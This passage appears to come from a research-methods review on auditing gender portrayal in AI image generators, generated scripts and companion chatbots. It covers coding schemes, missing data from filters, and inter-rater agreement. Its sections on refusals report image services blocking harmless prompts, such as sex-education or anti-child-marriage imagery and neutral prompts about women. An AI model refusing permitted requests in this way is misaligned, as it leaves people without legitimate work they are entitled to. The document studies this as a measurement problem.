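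The main finding is that negatively worded prompts drew higher ratings of sexual content "regardless of gender". The detailed results support this for men and women but not for non-binary people:

| Person in the prompt | Negative compared with neutral wording | Positive compared with neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Man | +0.44 | +0.58 |
| Woman | +0.47 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Non-binary person | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.19 (not significant) |

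Negative wording probably made no difference for non-binary people because their neutral images already had fairly high ratings, 0.43 points above those of women. For men, positive wording raised the ratings at least as much as negative wording did, so the effect isn't specific to "ugly" features. Some of the positive words, such as "alluring" and "sensuous", may themselves have led to sexualised images.

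The differences are about half a point on a six-point scale. The raters saw the prompt above each image, so a phrase such as "an overweight woman" could have influenced their judgement directly. The paper reports differences between groups but not the average for each group, so the plus and minus signs here rely on the researchers' account of which group scored higher.

### Whose idea of "sexualised"?

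Dinkar and colleagues chose their raters partly because they believe that a person's experience affects what they judge to be sexualised. If that is right, a count of sexualised characters depends on the coders as well as the pictures, since one coder may find a neckline indecent that another finds ordinary.

In *Imagining the Far East*, Lan, An and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people from China, Japan and South Korea to create images of an attractive East Asian woman with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6 and Stable Diffusion 3. The participants wrote their own prompts, produced 675 images, and explained in interviews what seemed biased about them. They were satisfied with only 44% of the images.

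The researchers sorted the complaints into 18 kinds of bias in four groups. The largest group was Westernisation, with 144 complaints about features such as heavy make-up or sharp cheekbones. Another 64 were about sexualisation and feminisation, 63 about cultural symbols, such as a mother wearing a kimono to the park, and 13 about slanted eyes. When participants described their ideal woman, none used a word like "sexy". Some objected to deep V-necks that a Western fashion magazine might show without comment.

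The study is good evidence of what these users noticed, but it can't show how often the models sexualise East Asian women by default, because every participant was asked for an attractive one. It also has no images of men or of other women for comparison.

Coding concrete cues separately, as with hair and make-up, lets readers apply their own standards here too. Coders from Seoul and London may disagree about whether a dress is too revealing, but both can record that it shows cleavage or ends above the knee. Only 15 of the 64 reports in Lan and colleagues' sexualisation and feminisation group were about revealing clothes. The others were about flawless "porcelain" skin, youth, dull eyes, a harsh gaze, slimness and long hair. A reader who considers long hair irrelevant can leave it out only if the researcher has published the separate counts.

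Coding separate cues reduces the disagreement but doesn't eliminate it, because someone still has to choose the cues. A fully dressed, childlike, doll-faced woman would score low on a scale based on exposed skin and reclining poses, even if East Asian viewers found the portrayal demeaning. Coders also need much more judgment to identify a "harsh gaze" than a "skirt above the knee". A researcher studying images from several cultures should therefore have people from those cultures help write the list of cues, and should report who did the coding.

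### Do later models still sexualise women more?

*Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studied nine versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and that several early image generators relied on. Most versions linked photographs of businesswomen and female doctors with sexual descriptions more strongly than photographs of men in the same jobs. An automated detector also flagged pictures of girls from two image generators as sexualised far more often than pictures of boys, for whom the rate never exceeded 9%.

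Ghosh and Caliskan reported in 2023 that Stable Diffusion tended to depict a "person" as a light-skinned Western man and to sexualise women of colour. The version they tested is now several generations old.

*Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* (Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) examined images generated from prompts that human raters had judged harmless. Of the 173 images that showed mostly women, 80% were sexually explicit, compared with 46% of the 145 that showed mostly men. These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would encounter, because the images came from a public contest to find failures in DALL-E 2 and older versions of Stable Diffusion. The gap between women and men could also partly reflect what the contestants chose to look for.

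The 2025 ratings from Dinkar and colleagues don't show the same pattern. The average ratings for women and men differed by only 0.05 points with neutral wording and 0.02 with negative wording. With positive wording, men's images were rated 0.43 points higher. The prompts and measures were different, so these ratings don't prove that the models improved, but they are a good reason not to assume that a newer model sexualises women more than men.

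### Pictures that never arrive

A low rate of sexualised images could mean that a model rarely generates them or that a filter blocks them. According to *OVERT* (2025), a test of how often image services refuse harmless requests, FLUX1.1-Pro filters images after generating them, while Imagen 3 filters both prompts and images.

A blocked picture is missing data, and its effect on the results depends on why it is missing. If a service randomly refuses half of all requests for pictures of women, the sample will contain too few women. This distorts any count of who appears, but the percentage of women who are sexualised will stay about the same. If the service instead blocks pictures because they look sexual, that percentage will fall. Statisticians call this "missing not at random", because whether a picture is missing depends on what the researcher wants to measure.

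In an invented example, a model produces sexualised pictures of women and men equally often. Its filter blocks 80% of the sexualised pictures of women, 40% of those of men, and nothing else.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sexualised pictures the model draws | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Sexualised pictures the filter blocks | 160 | 80 |
| Sexualised pictures that reach the researcher | 40 | 120 |
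| All pictures that reach the researcher | 840 | 920 |
| Sexualised share of what she sees | 4.8% | 13.0% |

If she codes only the pictures she receives, she will conclude that the model sexualises men almost three times as often as women. The same filter can hide a real difference. If the model sexualised 25% of women and 10% of men, she would receive 50 sexualised pictures out of 800 for women and 60 out of 960 for men. Both shares are 6.25%, so the model would appear to sexualise women and men equally often.

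If she recorded the refusals, she would avoid both mistakes. In the first case, she would know that 160 pictures of women were missing, but not what they showed. If none was sexualised, the model's true rate for women would be 40 in 1,000, or 4%. If all were, it would be 20%. The same calculation for men gives a range of 12% to 20%. The ranges overlap, so she couldn't say which gender the model sexualises more.

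The shares of 4.8% and 13.0% are still correct measures of what users of the service receive. Researchers need those figures to study what audiences might learn from generated pictures, but they need the unfiltered rates to study what the model learned from its training data.

### How much is missing, and whether gender matters

In some audits, refusals removed much of the sample. *CuRe* (2025), a study of cultural gaps in image models, obtained only 33.5% of the pictures it requested from DALL-E 3 in its "People" category, compared with 94.75% for architecture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 returned 98.8% of the "People" pictures, so any comparison of the two models' pictures in that category would be between very different samples.

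Refusal rates differ just as much among newer services. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotyped defaults, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 refused 44% of the prompts about race and 19% of those about professions, so its average bias score comes from a different mix of prompts than the other models' scores. It refused some neutral prompts every time, including one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women.

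*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that DALL-E 3's refusals were almost all about politics, especially outside the West, and that Imagen 3 refused no prompts. The paper's main analysis covers only the prompts that produced an image.

These studies show that refusals cluster by topic, but there is less evidence about gender. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) used 4,614 photo captions as prompts for Stable Diffusion and found that the model's safety checker was more likely to flag an image when the caption mentioned a woman. The checker flagged only 36 images, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model produced more sexual images of women or the checker more readily classified images of women as sexual. To separate these explanations, people would need to code the flagged images without knowing that the checker had flagged them.

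Balestri's *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024) found that the chatbot refused sensitive text requests about women far more often than similar requests about men, but refused nudity in pictures of both. The text result is therefore not evidence that image filters are stricter about women.

A filter can also change who appears even when it applies the same rule to everyone. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) found that masculine-looking people were more common overall in the generated images it studied, but feminine-looking people were over-represented in the sexually explicit ones. Removing every explicit image would therefore further reduce the share of feminine-looking people. The paper recommends that developers design filters to block explicit content and to limit differences in how they treat social groups.

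### Refusal as a result

Döring and colleagues treat refusal as a separate variable. They code over-blocking as 0 if a legitimate prompt produces an image and 1 if it produces a blocking message. The two coders always agreed, as expected when they only had to check whether there was a picture. Deciding whether a prompt is legitimate is harder, and researchers should do it before generating any images. Döring and colleagues give the example of a campaign picture against child marriage, which a filter might confuse with the abuse that the campaign opposes. They also mention sex education, reproductive health and the prevention of gendered violence, so over-blocking could make women's health and safety harder to illustrate.

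To include refusals in a gender study, the researcher needs one row per request instead of one per picture. She can compare how often the service refuses prompts that differ only in gender, such as "a woman at a swimming pool" and "a man at a swimming pool". She should record every attempt, because a prompt that fails four times and succeeds once would otherwise look as if the service had accepted it. If the service returns nothing, she should code clothing and pose as "no image" instead of zero, since a zero would count the missing character as not sexualised.

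Researchers should report the refusal rate next to the sexualisation rate. *OVERT* found that models which refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. The service with the lowest share of sexualised women in a comparison may also be the one that most often refuses harmless prompts, such as a request for a woman at a swimming pool.

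## Coding dialogue in generated scripts and in chats with a user

Readers learn much of what they know about a script's characters from dialogue. The measures coders use for dialogue can give conflicting results even for a short scene. Some also don't work in a chat with a role-play bot, where one of the speakers is the user.

### Eight lines on a leaking boat

Suppose a model writes a scene about four people on a leaking boat. Mara and Ines are women, and Paul and Dev are men. The coder enters one row per line:

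| Line | Speaker | Speaking to | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paul, the pump has failed and water is coming into the engine room." | Mara | Paul | 13 |
| "Dev, how long have we got?" | Paul | Dev | 6 |
| "Twenty minutes." | Dev | Paul | 2 |
| "I can fix the pump in ten if you shut off the power." | Ines | Paul | 13 |
| "Shut it off." | Paul | Dev | 3 |
| "Do you need the big torch?" | Mara | Ines | 6 |
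| "Yes, and ask Dev for his gloves." | Ines | Mara | 7 |
| "Dev, Ines needs your gloves." | Mara | Dev | 5 |

The simplest measure is each gender's share of the words. Mara and Ines speak 44 of the 55 words, or 80%. Their share of the lines is lower, at five of eight (63%), because the men's lines are shorter.

The Bechdel test, from a 1985 comic strip by Alison Bechdel, requires a film to have at least two women, who talk to each other, about something besides a man. A graded version scores a film from 0 to 3 by how many of these three requirements it meets. The boat scene scores 3 because Mara asks Ines whether she needs a torch.

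That six-word question would be enough for a whole film to pass the Bechdel test. Kagan, Chesney and Fire (2019), in *Using Data Science to Understand the Film Industry's Gender Gap*, list this as a weakness of the test and add that a film can pass while stereotyping its women. Of the 151 films from 2018 they examined, 100 passed.

Garcia, Weber and Garimella (2013), in *Gender Asymmetries in Reality and Fiction*, turned the test into a continuous score for each gender. Their unit is the dialogue, meaning a conversation between two characters:

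female score = dialogues between two women that mention no man ÷ all dialogues

The male score is calculated the same way with the genders swapped. If each pair's lines in the boat scene count as one dialogue, there are five: Mara and Paul, Paul and Dev, Ines and Paul, Mara and Ines, and Mara and Dev. Paul and Dev never mention a woman, so the male score is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. The two women mention a man, so the female score is 0. A human coder would pass their conversation because it is about equipment, but the software rejects any dialogue that contains a male name or pronoun, and this one contains "Dev" and "his".

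In 213 film scripts, the median male score was 0.07 higher than the median female score. The first *Star Wars* film scored 0.163 for men and 0 for women, because its five female characters never talk to each other. When Garcia and colleagues checked the software on Twitter conversations, 31% of the dialogues between men that it had flagged as mentioning a woman didn't mention one, sometimes because a surname looked like a woman's first name. The equivalent error rate for women was 20%, so the software probably understates the male score more than the female one.

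The fourth measure is who addresses whom. In the boat scene, women speak to men three times and to each other twice. Men speak to each other three times and never to a woman. When Ines offers to fix the pump, Paul responds by giving Dev an order.

To compare topics, the coder sorts each line by subject and checks whether women and men talk about different things. Here all eight lines are about the leak, so the women and men don't differ in topic.

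A researcher would conclude that women dominate the scene if they reported only word share, or that the men ignore the women if they reported only addressees. The second conclusion is probably closer to what most viewers would notice, but it leaves out that Mara and Ines do most of the useful talking. Reporting both measures takes little extra work once the coder has filled in the table.

### Who talks to whom in films and games

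Human-written fiction provides a reference point for these counts. In *Gender Bias in Video Game Dialogue* (2023), Rennick and colleagues found about half as much dialogue from female characters as from male ones. Part of the gap arose because games had fewer female characters, but the dialogue was also biased in whom female characters spoke to and what they said.

Khan, Griffiths and colleagues (2026), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, studied 38 screenplays, from *Last Tango in Paris* (1972) to *Logan* (2017). Two psychology students recorded the addressee of about 4,600 lines by hand, because software has trouble telling who is speaking to whom when three or more people are present. The researchers used a program to infer each character's gender from the first name. Their main gender table covers only 2,532 lines, presumably because the program couldn't classify every name.

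| Speaker | Lines to men | Lines to women | Share of the speaker's lines that go to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,019 (40.2% of all lines) | 677 (26.7%) | 60% |
| Women | 667 (26.3%) | 169 (6.7%) | 80% |

Khan and colleagues interpret this as a strong tendency for men to talk to men. But men speak two thirds of the lines and receive two thirds of them, so even if the speaker's gender had no effect on the choice of addressee, 44.6% of lines would go from man to man and 11.0% from woman to woman. Both actual figures are lower, which means that women and men talk to each other more than their shares of the dialogue predict. This is partly because people rarely address themselves, so the only woman in a scene can talk only to men.

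The researchers also looked at scenes with at least as many female as male speakers, where 44.6% of lines went from women to men and 12.7% from women to women. They conclude that men remain the main recipients of speech, but by their own counts women received 54% of the lines in those scenes. The group also includes every scene between one woman and one man, where every line must go to the other gender. A fairer test would use only scenes with at least two women and two men.

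In these films, men spoke to women 677 times and women spoke to men 667 times, a more useful result for judging a generated script. Conversation usually alternates, so a near tie is normal. The boat scene would stand out because it has three lines from women to men and none in return. A model that often wrote such scenes would produce a pattern that these films generally don't show.

The study also examined what happened after each line in 27 scenes with four or more speakers. When a character addressed someone of the other gender, that person replied directly 66% of the time, compared with 51% when both had the same gender. A third character joined in after 8% of lines between a woman and a man and 16% of same-gender lines. Since 64% of the characters in these scenes were men, most same-gender lines were between men, so the data can't show whether conversations between women are equally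 open to others.

### Two lines from GPT-4

For dialogue written by a model, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, provide an early example. They gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 prompts such as "Write two lines of dialogue between a woman and a man", treating the person named first as the first speaker. They generated 100 dialogues for each of the four possible pairs in each of six languages, then had language models sort the dialogues by topic. These are GPT-4's English results:

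| Topic | Woman to woman | Woman to man | Man to woman | Man to man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and general talk | 28% | 32% | 60% | 15% |
| Appearance | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hobbies | 18% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Career | 43% | 7% | 11% | 58% |
| Complaints and conflict | 0% | 39% | 7% | 6% |
| Affection | 0% | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Family and housework | 2% | 20% | 2% | 4% |

A woman who opened a conversation with a man usually greeted him, complained, or brought up family and housework. In one example, she says she can't believe he has forgotten her birthday again. Appearance was a rare topic in English but came up in 48% of the Chinese dialogues between two women and 51% of the Japanese ones.

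Zhao and colleagues emphasise that in all six languages, pairs of men talked about careers more than any other pair. They don't discuss a larger gap in the English table, where two women talked about careers in 43% of their dialogues and a woman and a man in only 7% or 11%, depending on who spoke first. In five of the six languages, both kinds of mixed pair discussed careers less often than two women did. GPT-4 seems to have often written the woman and man as a couple. Prompting it for dialogues between two colleagues, or two strangers on a train, would show how much of the difference in topics depends on this.

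The models are several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. The prompt also fixes the number of speakers, their genders and the number of lines, so the researchers chose most of what the other dialogue measures would count. Any newer audit that copies this design will have the same limit. As with images, 100 responses to one prompt are weak evidence of how a model responds to other prompts.

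An auditor who wants to use all the measures should leave the cast open, with a prompt such as "Write a scene in which four people try to save a leaking boat." The model then determines how many of the four are women, who speaks, and whom they address. By repeating this with many situations, the auditor can also use a measure that Garcia and colleagues consider unsuitable for single films, the share of dialogues between women that mention no man. It measures what women say to each other independently of how often they talk. One film rarely has enough dialogues between women to give a stable figure, but a model can write thousands of scenes.

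### When the user is one of the speakers

Character.AI and similar platforms let people create chatbot characters for others to talk to. The measures used for film can also be calculated for these chats, but most of the results mean very little.

Suppose a bot called Marcus writes 90 words per reply and the user types 10. Marcus has 90% of the words, but the same bot renamed Maria would also have most of them, because users type less than models do. Comparing the length of Marcus's replies with Maria's is more useful than comparing either bot with the user.

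When a user chats with a bot, the result of the Bechdel test depends on which bot the user picked. A woman's chat can pass only if she picked a female character, and then it passes as soon as they discuss something other than a man. Applying the test requires knowing the user's gender, which the researcher often doesn't. Counting who each message is addressed to is also uninformative, because in a chat between two speakers every message goes to the other one.

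Coders can record who solves the problem only if the story has an ending, and many chats don't have one. The user may stop for reasons unrelated to the story, such as going to bed. She can also change an outcome she dislikes. If the bot's character rescues hers from a dragon, for example, she can write that her own character killed it instead.

### What the creator wrote

Before a chat begins, a coder can still analyse the bot's profile, which works much like a short piece of published fiction. Character.AI requires only a name and a greeting, the bot's opening message. Creators can also add a 50-character tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, and a definition of up to 32,000 characters with instructions on how the bot should behave (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026, *Caught in a Mafia Romance*).

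In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) found descriptions for 33% of bots and definitions for only 4%, so they studied greetings. They collected these between July 2024 and January 2025, starting with creators featured on the home page and following links to the accounts those creators followed. This gave them 2,135,118 English greetings longer than 50 letters.

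Greetings often tell the user who she is, as in "you are a new student". Lee and Joseph used software to compare the phrases that followed "you are" with those that described anyone else. Typical words for users included "friend" and "alone", while the other characters were "rude", "cold" or bullies. Two graduate students who didn't know the purpose of the study then judged 300 greetings each:

| Compared with the other characters, the user is | Powerful | Feminine |
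|---|---|---|
| More | 16.8% | 33.3% |
| Less | 42.8% | 9.7% |
| About the same, or unclear | 40.4% | 57.0% |

The power result is fairly clear. The gender result is weaker, because in most cases the students saw no difference or couldn't tell. The two judgements may also have influenced each other. A coder who reads that the user is shy and cornered may infer from this that the user is feminine, and the study would then record the coder's stereotype as the creator's. A safer rule would accept only explicit evidence of gender, such as "girlfriend" or "his daughter", and would have coders judge power from facts such as rank, money or who has locked the door.

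The definition of power greatly affects how often coders find it unequal. The two students saw unequal power in about 60% of greetings. Kieserman and colleagues' coders, who looked for unequal money, status or physical strength, found it in 16% of a random sample of profiles. The samples and the material differ somewhat, but the coding rules probably account for most of the gap.

### Why most popular bots are men

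Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.76 million bots between April and August 2025, then analysed the 1,468 most popular and 1,000 chosen at random. Of the popular bots, 88% had a stated gender. Among those, 87% included at least one male character and only 17% included a female one. The figures total more than 100% because one bot can play several people, such as a family.

A language model extracted the genders, and it was right for 93% of the bots with a stated gender in a hand-checked sample. People coded the relationships:

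| The profile sets up | Most popular bots | Random bots |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Controlling or obsessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

In a chat, the user plays one of the two leads, so when a woman chats with a male bot, the cast is one woman and one man. Figures of 87% for men and 17% for women therefore mean something different here than in a film, where they would suggest that the writers had left women out.

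In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied Character.AI's official Discord community and found that 61.9% of the most engaged users were female or non-binary. Half were aged 13 to 17, and 59% made their own characters. Active members of a fan community may differ from ordinary users, but many popular bots are plausibly boyfriends written for, and often by, girls and young women.

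The male majority therefore isn't good evidence that women are missing from these stories. The roles are stronger evidence of stereotyping, because male characters often have power that the user lacks. All four relationship patterns in the table are also more common among the popular bots than the random ones, so audiences seem to favour them. Lee and Joseph point out that romance fiction has long used similar plots. They also note that feminist scholars disagree about whether such plots reinforce gender roles or give readers a way to question them, a disagreement that counting the patterns can't settle.

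### Coding the conversation itself

Neither study of profiles examined chats, and a profile shows only how its creator wanted the bot to behave. Coding what happens next requires rules that say when each code applies:

| Code | What the coder records | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| User's role | The job, status or relationship that the bot gives the user | Whenever the bot introduces or changes it |
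| Deference | Whether the bot's character drops its own wish or opinion | Only after the user disagrees |
| Flirtation | The first romantic or sexual remark, and who made it | Every chat |
| Initiative | Who proposes the next event | Every turn |
| Response to goodbye | Whether the character accepts, pleads or blames | When the user says she is leaving |

The last column matters most for deference. If no one disagrees with a bot, it has no chance to defer, and coding it as "not deferential" would make it look more assertive than it is.

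Coders should also record when in the chat each thing happens, because a bot's behaviour can drift. Suppose a researcher writes one profile, makes a female and a male version, and runs many chats with each. These numbers are invented:

| Replies that flirt | Turns 1–10 | Turns 11–20 | Turns 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female version | 2% | 12% | 34% |
| Male version | 14% | 16% | 18% |

Both versions average 16%, so a count for the whole chat would show no difference. But the male character flirts at a fairly steady rate, while the female character starts out reserved and becomes much more flirtatious than he is. An audit of only the first ten turns would wrongly suggest that the male character flirts more.

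The hardest part of such an experiment is deciding what the user says. Messages written in advance stop making sense once the chats diverge. A second language model could play the user, but it might flirt or defer too, and then the results would reflect both models' behavior. Short messages that fit almost any situation, such as "What happens next?", are a reasonable compromise, although real users rarely write that way for thirty turns.

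Some user reports suggest that drift happens. Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 Reddit posts, in which some users complained that bots turned family scenes romantic. One user said a bot proposed marriage after a single compliment. Complaints that filters made bots too tame were far more common. People post when something annoys them, so these posts can't show how often bots drift or whether female and male characters drift differently. When a filter cuts off a reply, the missing text creates the same problem as a blocked picture.

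### A tester who asked for women

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, studied companion apps by using them instead of analysing profiles. In November 2025 they followed a script in five apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi), creating accounts, sending a few messages, and buying and cancelling subscriptions. Annotators watched recordings of each session and noted every instance of several problems.

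Of the 55 instances of stereotyping or erotica found, six were assumptions about the user, 17 were stereotyped characters, and 32 were objectification or erotica. Linky accounted for 33 of the 55, including images of partly dressed women and a woman in revealing clothes who struggles to lift heavy things. Replika had only two.

The tester registered as a man and asked to chat with women. An app that follows this request will show mostly women, so most of the characters it can sexualise will be women. The count therefore can't show whether these apps sexualise women more than men, and a woman looking for men might have seen just as many bare chests. However, Rauh and colleagues report that stereotyped and erotic content appeared before the tester had stated a preference. This evidence is better because it shows what the app offers by default.

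To separate what the app tends to show from what the tester asked for, researchers could repeat the script with a man seeking men, a woman seeking men, a woman seeking women, and someone who skips the question wherever the app allows it. They would also need to count screens, because 55 is the number of sightings, and annotators have more chances to find something in an app with more pages.

Some of the 55 came from menus and advertising, some from characters that other users had made, and some from messages that either a person or a model could have written. For instance, Paradot's designers, not a language model, chose the app's limited or conventional body-type options.

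### Three authors of one character

A film has many writers, but they finish their work before the audience sees it. A chat character has at least three authors: the person who wrote the profile, the model that writes the replies, and the user, whose messages steer the character during the chat. When a bot misbehaved, some of the Reddit users in Kieserman and colleagues' study called the creator inexperienced, some blamed the company, and one asked a fellow user what he or she had done to make the bot so aggressive.

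The source of a line is sometimes easy to identify. One popular bot opens as a celebrity boss who tells the user, his assistant, "Good girls don't talk back, do they?" The line is part of the greeting, so neither the user nor the chat can have produced it. A coder working from a live chat should still check the settings, because creators can have the model write a new variation of the greeting for each chat, and the wording may then be the model's.

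After the greeting, coders can record who introduced each trait. If the profile describes a gentle librarian, the user asks only about books, and the bot calls the user "sweetheart" in its third reply, the endearment came from the model. If the user flirted first, its source is much harder to determine. Researchers can also score the replies with the power and agency word lists they use for stories, but only after separating the bot's words from the user's.

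The profile doesn't fully control what the model says either. Kieserman and colleagues made 40 test bots that gave the character's age as 21 in one of four fields. When asked their age, 39 answered correctly and one refused, so the model seems to use every field. They then made 50 more bots whose fields gave conflicting ages. No field consistently determined the answer, and bots with more conflicts were more likely to give an age that appeared in none of their fields. A coder who finds "shy" in the tagline and "ruthless" in the definition therefore can't predict which trait the character will show in a chat.

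Many bots also borrow from a fourth source, existing fiction. In the same study, 39% of the popular bots and 57% of the random ones included a character from an existing film, game or other fictional world. A bot with a famous name and a one-line greeting may still have a full personality, because the model has learned about the character from the original work and fans' writing about it.

Researchers may soon find it harder to get such material. Character.AI has already closed the site map that Kieserman and colleagues used to begin their collection. In November 2025 it also stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, so the existing samples reflect an audience that has partly gone. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). In early December it said that a buyer had won the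 auction for the platform, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The new owner may not keep profiles open to the public. Both teams that collected profiles offer their data to other researchers on request, and those copies may become the best record of what the creators wrote.

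## Who codes the characters, and how agreement is checked

Every count of characters depends on who applied the codebook. Researchers usually check the coding by comparing the answers of coders who worked separately. This comparison is harder to interpret for generated characters, because a model's pictures are often nearly identical in the feature being coded. In many recent audits, software also does some of the coding, and it may have been trained on much the same material as the model that made the characters.

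### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which the coders give the same answer. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a handbook chapter, gives an example with 100 items and two categories. Both coders choose the first category for 35 items and the second for 40, so they agree on 75%. Some of those matches could be due to chance, since two people guessing between two categories will often agree.

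Cohen's kappa tries to remove the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen estimated chance agreement from how often each coder used each category. In the example, one coder chose the first category for 55% of items and the other for 40%. If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would have chosen the first category 22% of the time (0.55 × 0.40) and the second 27% of the time (0.45 × 0.60). Chance agreement is therefore 49%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) = 0.51. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

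Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement from all the coders' answers pooled together. It also works with more than two coders, missing answers and ranked scales, which makes it convenient for large coding teams.

The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance. For a yes/no code, if *q* is the average share of "yes" answers,

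chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*)

According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, when there are more than two categories, the researcher adds up *q* × (1 − *q*) for every category and divides the sum by the number of categories minus one. The result can never be higher than 0.5.

### When almost every face smiles

Suppose two coders judge whether the faces in 100 generated portraits are smiling. Both code 96 as smiling. Of the other four, each coder marks two as unsmiling that the other marks as smiling. For comparison, they also code a balanced sample of 100, where they agree on 48 smiling faces and 48 unsmiling ones and disagree on the other four in the same way.

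| | Nearly all smiling | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Chance agreement, by Cohen's method | 0.961 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | −0.02 | 0.92 |
| Alpha | −0.02 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement, by Gwet's method | 0.039 | 0.50 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

If two coders disagree on four characters in 100, kappa is 0.92 when their agreements are split evenly between two categories, but slightly below zero when all their agreements are in one category. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes the same pattern, in which kappa can be negative while AC1, another measure of agreement, stays close to the raw agreement.

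A defender of kappa would say the low score is deserved. Two people who each marked a random 98% of portraits as smiling would agree on about 96 out of 100, as these coders did. The coders never marked the same face as unsmiling, so the data give no evidence that they can identify the same unsmiling faces.

A defender of AC1 would reply that coders don't guess when they see a broad, toothy smile. On this view, chance agreement happens only when a coder is unsure, so it makes no sense to attribute nearly all 96 matches to chance. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, argues that kappa's chance term should never exceed 0.5, although it can range from 0 to 1. In the smiling example it is 0.961.

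But if both coders tick "yes" on every portrait without looking, their agreement is perfect, AC1's chance term is zero, and AC1 is 1, the highest possible score. Kappa can't be calculated in that case because its formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) report in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* that experts disagree about which estimates of chance are legitimate.

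Neither coefficient can show that the coders would recognise an unsmiling face, because the sample contains at most four and the coders never agreed on one. Calculating agreement separately for each answer makes this clear. The other coder agreed with 192 of the 196 "yes" answers (98%) but with none of the four "no" answers.

Researchers can check whether coders agree on smiles by using a separate test sample with plenty of smiling and serious faces. It would be better to ask each model for both kinds of face than to combine portraits from DALL-E 3, where everyone smiled in the study by Weinmann and colleagues, with portraits from Midjourney, where almost nobody did. With the combined portraits, coders might learn to recognise the platform instead of the smile. Researchers still need the original sample to estimate how often a model draws smiles, because the balanced sample tests only the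 coders.

Kappa and AC1 also need different verbal labels. Researchers often call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1. In the comparison that Gwet co-wrote, one set of psychiatric ratings had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so on that scale the agreement would be "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

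The codebook by Döring and colleagues reports AC1 values without the number of images in each category. Its 0.93 for sexualised appearance could therefore mean that the coders recognise sexualisation well, or that the 60 test images contained hardly any of it. Publishing the table of both coders' answers would show which, and would take very little space.

### Coding gender when there is nobody to ask

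In a film, a coder can often check a character's gender against the script or the cast list. AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, looked for pronouns on actors' IMDb and Wikipedia pages. An AI-generated engineer has no biography or stated pronouns to check, so coders can record only their own impression of the figure's gender. Boston University's *AI-Generated News Headline Image Codebook* states in a footnote that the answers "represent the views of the annotator only".

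Codebooks differ in the options they give coders who are unsure of a character's gender. Weinmann and colleagues use two categories, woman and man. The Boston codebook adds "unable to distinguish gender", and Döring and colleagues have both a "non-binary or gender-diverse-appearing" category and a "not codable" one.

Suppose a model draws 100 engineers. Sixty look like men and 20 like women, 12 have their faces hidden by visors, and eight are clearly visible but androgynous. The choice of categories changes the result:

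| Scheme | Men | Women | Other answers | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories, with coders guessing "man" when unsure | 80 | 20 | None | 20% |
| Two categories plus "not codable" | 60 | 20 | 20 not codable | 25% of those coded |
| Separate codes for androgynous and hidden | 60 | 20 | 8 androgynous, 12 hidden | 23% of those visible |

Two coders might agree perfectly on a character's gender because they share a stereotype, such as assuming that an engineer in a visor is a man. Every reliability coefficient would count this as agreement. High agreement on gender is therefore reassuring only if coders have little to guess, as is usually the case with close-up portraits.

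A "not codable" option avoids the guessing, but it combines figures whose gender cues are hidden with figures who show both masculine and feminine cues. A researcher who wants to know whether a model ever draws androgynous people needs to separate the two groups. The Boston codebook partly does this with a question on whether lighting, contrast or blur makes the subject's race, gender or age hard to identify.

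A catch-all category can be even harder to interpret. For *Scalable Content Analysis of Social Media Videos Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gorni Silvestrini's 2025–26 master's thesis from the University of Padua, psychologists labelled TikTok accounts as "man", "woman" or "other". The "other" category contained 50 of the 612 accounts, but it covered non-binary people, groups and pets, so the count doesn't show how many non-binary people were in the sample.

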